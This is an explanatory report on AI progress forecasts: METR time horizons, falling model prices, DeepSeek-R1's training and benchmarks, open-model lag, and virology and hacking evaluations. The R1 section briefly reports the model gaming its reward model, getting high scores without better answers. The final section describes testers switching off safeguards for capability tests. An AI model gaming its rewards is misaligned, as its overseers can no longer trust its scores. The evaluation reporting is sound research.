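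A more awkward problem is that the 80% horizons in LEAP's questions can fall when a model gets better at hard tasks, even if it has become no worse at anything, as METR explained in a January note. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, α and β, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which implies more failures on short tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. Moss also found that four different growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but diverge widely after that, so forecasters who agree about every past measurement could still reasonably give different dates for eight-hour tasks.

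Two statistical reanalyses from autumn 2026 examine the human times. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂(t)), which they fitted to the data and kept the same for every model. The fitted curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the flexible curve was not just following noise, they fitted it on about four fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted results on the others. It did better than the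 straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they used.

This finding mostly concerns the models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and some of its successors gained many minutes by crossing the flat stretch. Growth rates measured from 2024 include part of that stretch, so forecasters had some reason to distrust the 118-day and 89-day figures. They had less reason to distrust the fast growth in 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about an hour, and the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than those they studied. That possibility makes the November estimates harder to compare with earlier ones.

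*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another reanalysis, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allows for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. They might have needed much longer, so leaving them out makes tasks seem shorter than they are. Counting their attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

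Doubling times are more robust because a consistent error cancels out. Suppose every human time were 2.3 times too long. Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would then be about 2.2 hours, and a 40-hour horizon would be about 17, but they would still be three doublings apart. Cotra's median was only 2.3 doublings above her starting point, so her January forecast would still have been too low. The error would not cancel out if it were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers.

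The time horizon becomes a less clear measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one small bug, whereas a month-long project splits fairly easily into parts. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a larger project while others do the pieces, and their time horizon as a group could rise very quickly. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. She noted in March that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. Both have unusually precise specifications, and she thought the horizon for such work was already above 100 hours, while the best model's measured horizon on METR's ordinary tasks was 12 hours.

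Agents can do much worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the extrapolated horizons from a general index of AI ability, and METR did not measure them directly, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The difference is in the direction METR warned of. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running a test. Cotra and LEAP's respondents were forecasting METR's measure, so the gap does not make forecasts that were too low any more accurate. But someone could forecast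 the time horizon correctly and still expect agents to take over ordinary work much sooner than they do.

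## Cheaper models and the arrival of DeepSeek-R1

METR measures how capable the strongest models are, whatever they cost to run. AI can also progress when an ability that once required the strongest model becomes available at a small fraction of its old price. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at about 4% of its price. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it.

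Much of the evidence on prices consists of trends that people measured afterwards, and not of forecasts that anyone can grade.

### The price of a fixed ability

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. To measure whether AI is getting cheaper, researchers choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The price of the newest model is a poor measure because each new model can do more than the last.

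Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks, up to February 2025. One was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows each model that lowered the price of reaching that score. Prices combine the charges for input and output text.

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
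| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell from $37.50 to $0.12, or about 312-fold, in 21 months. To compare this with other periods, one can convert it to a yearly rate:

yearly fall = (first price ÷ last price)^(1 ÷ number of years)

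A 312-fold fall in price over 1.75 years works out to 312^(1 ÷ 1.75), or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line to all six prices instead of comparing the first with the last. Neither figure shows that most of the fall came between November 2023 and May 2024, after which the price hardly moved for seven months. The ability being priced is also slight, since each question has four options and guessing would score 25%.

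Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a given model's score on a benchmark fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 63-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The 900-fold rate extends that trend line to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

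The best-known figure comes from Stanford's *AI Index 2025*. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, Stanford reported that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This figure is probably not independent of Epoch AI's data, which contain the same two prices for the same level on MMLU. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, so one company's pricing decision accounts for the first tenfold fall. After that, the price fell about eightfold a year.

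Newer estimates that track prices by class of model, rather than for a fixed level of ability, show much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. A cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model in 2023, so a buyer who wanted only the older model's level of ability would have seen a steeper fall.

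Token prices can also mislead when some models write much more than others to answer the same question. Erol and colleagues, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), instead measured the expected cost of a correct answer. If an attempt costs two cents and the model is right half the time, a correct answer costs four cents on average. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a selection of problems from the MATH test, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A forecaster who applied the fastest token-price trends to hard reasoning would have greatly overestimated the fall in cost.

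### Why the price falls

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could train an equally capable model a year later with about a sixth of the computing power.

This saving affects training directly and the price of using a model indirectly. Epoch AI estimates the arithmetic needed for training as

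training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, plus the computation that relates the token to earlier text. If a developer uses a sixfold saving in training compute to shrink the model and its training text by the same factor, each shrinks by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, so the model takes about 2.4 times less compute to run. It takes even less if the developer shrinks only the model.

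Developers have favoured small models trained on a lot of text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 analysis had recommended for making the best use of a training budget. But a company that expects to answer billions of questions can spend more on training to save money on every answer.

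A second saving comes from using only part of a model at a time. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, from which the model selects eight for each token, and one additional expert that it always uses. If it used every parameter, it would need about 18 times as much arithmetic. The saving in hardware is smaller, because the computers must still hold all the parameters in memory.

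DeepSeek-V3 does much better on benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took around twice as much computing power to train. Epoch AI attributes this to design improvements that the Llama model lacks, and possibly to better data.

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1's development to train six smaller models, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. All six reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models. The examples are valuable because they contain the reasoning as well as the answer. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* points out that OpenAI showed users only a short summary of o1's reasoning, while R1 displayed all of its own. R1's release therefore gave every other developer a supply of reasoning to train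 on.

Newer chips also make models cheaper because they do more work per dollar. A chip can do more calculations if it stores each number with fewer digits. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, half the length developers commonly used.

Finally, competition lowers prices even when costs stay the same. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, many others can sell access to it, and the investment firm a16z argues that this reduced profit margins throughout the industry. Shrinking margins are one reason a price can fall 40-fold in a year when algorithms improve only sixfold. But a company can give up its profit margin only once, so price falls from this cause should eventually stop. a16z expected costs to keep falling, perhaps more slowly, but gave no rate or date for checking the prediction.

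### Why spending can still rise

A user's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls by 90% but the user needs 20 times as many tokens, the bill doubles. Reasoning models have had this effect because they may write thousands of tokens before giving a short answer, and agents that work for hours use even more.

Most buyers also stop using GPT-4-level models once these become nearly free. Many move to newer models that can do more, so the price of GPT-4-level models no longer affects what they spend.

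Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. AI companies' revenue can therefore rise even as the price of any given ability falls sharply. A forecaster who correctly predicted the fall in prices could still greatly underestimate total spending.

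### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they started from the base version of V3, which had learned to continue text but had no special training in reasoning. They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, without giving it any human examples of reasoning.

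In each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions and generated 16 answers to each. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code on test cases. It gave one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, but it did not evaluate the reasoning itself.

The training method then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

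advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others, but limits how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems occasionally.

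Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. After about 8,000 steps, it used the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered part of its reasoning.

But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. So for R1, Guo and colleagues started with a few thousand readable examples and added a small reward for keeping to one language. They then trained the model on the 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also covered general helpfulness and safety.

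DeepSeek could not check helpfulness with a simple program, so it had another model score R1's answers. R1 learned to get high scores from that model without giving better answers, so DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Testing a change to a large program takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41 points higher on the AIME.

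### R1 compared with o1

The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for R1 beside the scores OpenAI had reported for the December 17, 2024 version of o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
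| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 beat o1 by small margins and lost by larger ones. o1 was ahead on six of the 11 results DeepSeek compared, though two of those six came from the same programming contest site. Epoch AI judged the two models comparable for most uses but expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well.

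OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the preview and five weeks after the o1 version in the table.

R1 was much closer to o1 in ability than in price. It cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI thought the gap arose mainly because OpenAI charged a large markup while DeepSeek sold R1 for little more than it cost to run, and that the models' efficiency had little to do with it. If so, the price of reasoning could already have been much lower before R1's launch.

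### What the training cost includes

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Guo and colleagues later put the additional training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. The two figures total about $5.9 million.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Epoch AI checked the figure for V3 against the model's size and the amount of training text, and found it plausible and, if anything, a little high. It also estimated that R1's additional training cost around $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later published.

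These sums cover only the final training runs and leave out earlier research, trial runs, salaries and other overheads. They also don't show what it cost to obtain the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3. The $294,000 figure is especially easy to misread, because a developer without a model as good as V3 could not have made R1 for that amount. The figures show that one successful training run had become cheap, but they are little guide to what it costs to run a leading AI company.

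According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on training on the output of other companies' models. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web text used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this was not deliberate but may have helped V3 indirectly. OpenAI's spending on its own models may therefore have made V3 cheaper to develop.

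### Did R1 arrive early?

R1 surprised investors, and US share prices fell sharply after its release. It is less clear that it contradicted many written forecasts.

The closest thing to a baseline is an estimate Epoch AI published in November 2024. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model matched the best closed models "with a lag of about one year". People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, matched the first version of GPT-4 after about 16 months.

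Cottier measured a past lag and did not say when an open model would match o1. A reader who assumed the lag would stay at a year would have expected a match in September 2025, a year after the preview. Counting from early November 2024, the expected wait was about ten months and the actual wait was two and a half, which gives a wait ratio of 0.25. That is similar to the ratios for olympiad gold, although it comes from extending a measured lag and not from a forecaster's median.

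The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, correctly predicted in 2024 that within a year an open alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". The report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts this among its best predictions and says R1 fulfilled it within three months.

The grade is a little generous. It is based on the AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, where R1 beat o1 by less than one point each time. The AIME had 30 problems that year, so each problem was worth more than three points. R1 had caught up with o1 on these tests, but "surpassed" is a strong word for such small leads. The forecast also gave no probability, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters thought it likely or were making a bold guess. Of the report's 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

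R1 was early by the standard of earlier open models, but it had an advantage over Llama 3.1, which had to match GPT-4 mainly by using a huge amount of computing power. The improvement in o1 came from a new training method that took little computing power to apply to an existing model, and DeepSeek already had a suitable model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had developed most of what went into R1 gradually during 2024. People who had followed its earlier models had less reason to be surprised than investors did.

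### How far behind open models are in 2026

Even after R1, the best open models, most of them Chinese, are still several months behind the best closed ones, although estimates of the gap vary with the test.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. In October 2025, it found that the best open models were three months behind the best models overall on average, or seven points on the index. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

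In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a leading open model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested its hacking skills and found a lag of four months on short tasks and seven months on longer ones. AISI's earlier tests of open models had found lags of six to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the public Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and estimates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

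| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | General ability | about 12 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Index of ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of ability | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 | Public index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own set of tests | about 6 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Questions about assembling furniture | about 7 |
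| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 |

The lag of open models therefore shrank considerably between 2024 and 2025 and has not clearly narrowed since. Epoch AI's index suggests that it has widened slightly, while AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking. The tests differ too much for the higher figures from autumn 2026 to show that open models have fallen further behind since May.

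The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a model one year behind could handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same is true of a model only six months behind. If open models trail by about as much on METR's tasks as on the tests above, they could still finish tasks only about a third as long as the leader's after their lag fell from 12 months to six.

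### Why equal scores overstate equality

Open models often seem closer to the best closed models on well-known public benchmarks than on other tests. GLM-5.2, for example, matched GPT-5.4 on the public index but only the older GPT-5.2 on CAISI's tests, which nearly doubles its estimated lag behind the best closed models.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best closed models at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead places V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released almost ten months before V3, and records this as the widest lag for any leading open model.

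As with the ARC-AGI puzzles, developers may have trained their models on questions like those in a public benchmark. The training text may also include copies of the questions by accident. Guo and colleagues removed passages from their training data that closely matched test questions, but they acknowledge that this would not catch a reworded question. These problems also raise the scores of closed models, so public benchmarks exaggerate the progress of both open and closed models. They understate how far open models lag behind closed ones only if the scores of open models are inflated more.

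The furniture test may be a better guide to ordinary abilities, because developers have had little reason to train for it. Epoch AI asked models about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models trailed by about seven months, compared with four on the general index. The test is narrow, with only 60 photographs, but the difference is in the same direction as for GLM-5.2.

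Leading one public ranking is even weaker evidence of equality. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. In *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the State of AI Report counts its prediction as correct because Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, took first place for web development on the Arena site in July 2026. It adds that Kimi K3 led on one kind of task, not in AI generally.

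### Export rules and the lag

US export rules have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy and shaped how DeepSeek worked. To comply with the rules at the time, Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips than its H100. Epoch AI puts the H800's connection speed at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, compared with 225 for the H100.

Slow connections are a serious problem for a model like V3, whose experts sit on different chips. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this traffic could have taken 11 days of a 55-day training run if all of it had gone over the slowest links. DeepSeek reduced the problem by running calculations and data transfers at the same time and by steering each token toward experts that were close together. It still used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical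 capacity.

The rules therefore made training harder but didn't prevent DeepSeek from producing a model close to the best. How much the rules delayed DeepSeek is unknown. The estimates of the lag compare release dates and scores, so they can't separate the effect of scarce chips from differences in money, staff, data or access to rivals' output. They also mix comparisons of open and closed models with comparisons of Chinese and American ones, which aren't the same because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

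### A forecast that open models would catch up

At least one forecaster expected open models to have caught up by now. Doubleword, which sells software for running AI models, gave a date in the title of its forecast, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The best open models were still some months behind on that date, so the forecast was too early.

Doubleword's own data gave reason to doubt that open models would soon draw level, because their average lag across 18 measures of ability had stayed almost constant at just under five months. Open models had caught up quickly in programming, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but they had slipped further behind on most of the other measures. A forecaster who looked mainly at programming would have expected the overall gap to close soon.

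## Virology knowledge and hacking skill

Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back. The lag between open and closed models therefore matters most for abilities that people could misuse. Two that governments and AI companies watch closely are virology knowledge and hacking skill.

### The virology forecast

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put that risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems.

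In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent predicted that AI would first match a top team of virologists after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then measured how well teams of virologists did and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

A median forecast of after 2030 gives only an upper limit on the wait ratio. The institute says AI reached some of the abilities within months of the survey. If respondents answered six months before April 2025, they expected to wait at least 6.25 years, and the ratio is at most 0.08. If they answered a year before, it is at most 0.15. Both limits are below the ratios for olympiad gold and similar to those for the Millennium problems.

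Some of this error may have come from overestimating the virologists. The institute measured their scores only after it had collected the forecasts, so respondents had to guess how well a top team would do as well as how fast AI would improve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test's 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and working out why an experiment failed. Of these, 172 require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. A respondent who expected virologists to score 80% would have set AI a much harder target than the real one.

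### From test scores to laboratory work

A test question describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and then carry out the advice by hand. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that even benchmarks designed around practical laboratory skills leave out many real-world complications. It adds that companies disclose little about most of their other biological tests, so outsiders cannot tell what those tests measure.

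Two controlled studies tested how much AI helps people, with very different results. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, ran one of them entirely on computers. Non-experts with language models did better than non-experts with only the internet on nearly all the tasks, and they beat specialists on several benchmarks. The exception was a long virology task. The researchers had supplied a key paper for it, which probably left the models with less to add.

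The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised controlled trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instructions for the experiments. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

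The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 who had language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Partial progress gives some evidence that the models helped. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker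 evidence than the main result.

The models were least useful for tasks that needed exact details, which they often got wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial tested beginners with mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about trained biologists or late-2026 models.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts from Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

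| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

At a success rate of 27%, 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. In the institute's two surveys on AI and biology, forecasters had therefore underestimated the test score in one and overestimated the practical help in the other. This fits the view that the direction of the error depends on the kind of question. But the second group of forecasters may have known about o3's virology score and raised their expectations because of it, in which case they applied the lesson of the earlier mistake to a question where it did not hold.

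Forecasters also overestimated how well people would do without AI, so some of their error had nothing to do with AI. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates both with and without it. They seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner, the reverse of Christiano's mistake about the olympiad. Yet their forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate for the core tasks. They may have judged AI's contribution fairly well but overestimated the beginners, though 17 people are too few to be confident of this.

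Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They agreed this closely even though most of them could not yet have used the 2026 models. Like Cotra in March 2026, they may have moved too far after a single result.

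Epoch AI cites the institute's first survey as a sign that experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated "uplift", the practical help that AI gives. But that survey compared forecasts with a test score, so the laboratory trial is better evidence about uplift. OpenAI raised its own rating for biological and similar risks in 2025, which respondents to the AI Digest survey had thought unlikely. However, that rating is the company's judgment rather than a count of successful beginners.

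### AISI's simulated networks

Hacking tests can come closer to the real activity, since both take place on computers. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, at first with short exercises that each covered one skill. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

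AISI also builds simulated company networks, in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed it in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second network that the earlier version had failed.

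These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, the model started with access, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI's next major test addressed part of that doubt. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had planted a way in, so a model had to find a weakness the designers did not know about.

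On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
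| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. It remains unknown how they would do against an active security team. But the models went from occasional success on a weak network to complete success on a strong one in only about seven months, and they saturated AISI's hardest test the first time they took it.

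### Rates of progress and dated expectations

AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

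AISI said that its fitted curve was not a prediction, so this does not count as a failed forecast. But a hacking forecast based on either trend would have been too low, even at the faster rate. For the software tasks in the previous year's data, by contrast, Cotra would have done well to extend the recent trend.

The hacking estimates have some of the same weaknesses as METR's. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without a limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure did not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also found that progress had sped up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's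 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI does not seem to have published a date by which it expected a model to beat Zero Energy. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing afterwards that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Without a dated forecast, the result counts as a surprise rather than an underprediction, as with version 3 of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The AI Digest survey did include a dated forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and its median was too low.

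Forecasts of the damage that criminals will do with such skills have not yet resolved. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, experts predicted how much money people would report losing to cybercrime in complaints to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median forecast for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

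Both numbers imply that growth in losses will slow. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The $70 billion forecast assumes rapid progress in AI but requires growth of only 22% a year. The experts may be right, since three years is a short trend and much of the total comes from fraud rather than breaking into networks. But they again predicted less than the recent trend would give if it continued.

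### Withheld models and removed safeguards

Companies usually want to publish their best scores, but a high score on a dangerous ability may bring scrutiny or restrictions. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected companies not to report strong hacking results, but companies did report them. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is one reason the respondents' forecasts were too low.

A company can also publish a score and withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A question about the best reported score could then resolve months before a question about what the public can use. Olympiad forecasts differed in a similar way, on whether the winning AI had to be open-source. If a company delays publishing a result, the ability arrived earlier than the record shows, so the true wait ratio is lower than the measured one.

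Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it can be. AISI switched off the hacking safeguards for Zero Energy, and Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. These results therefore show what the models can do without those protections, and a customer might get much less from them, depending on the safeguards. But in Scale AI's study, nearly 90% of participants said safeguards had not seriously hindered their search for sensitive information.

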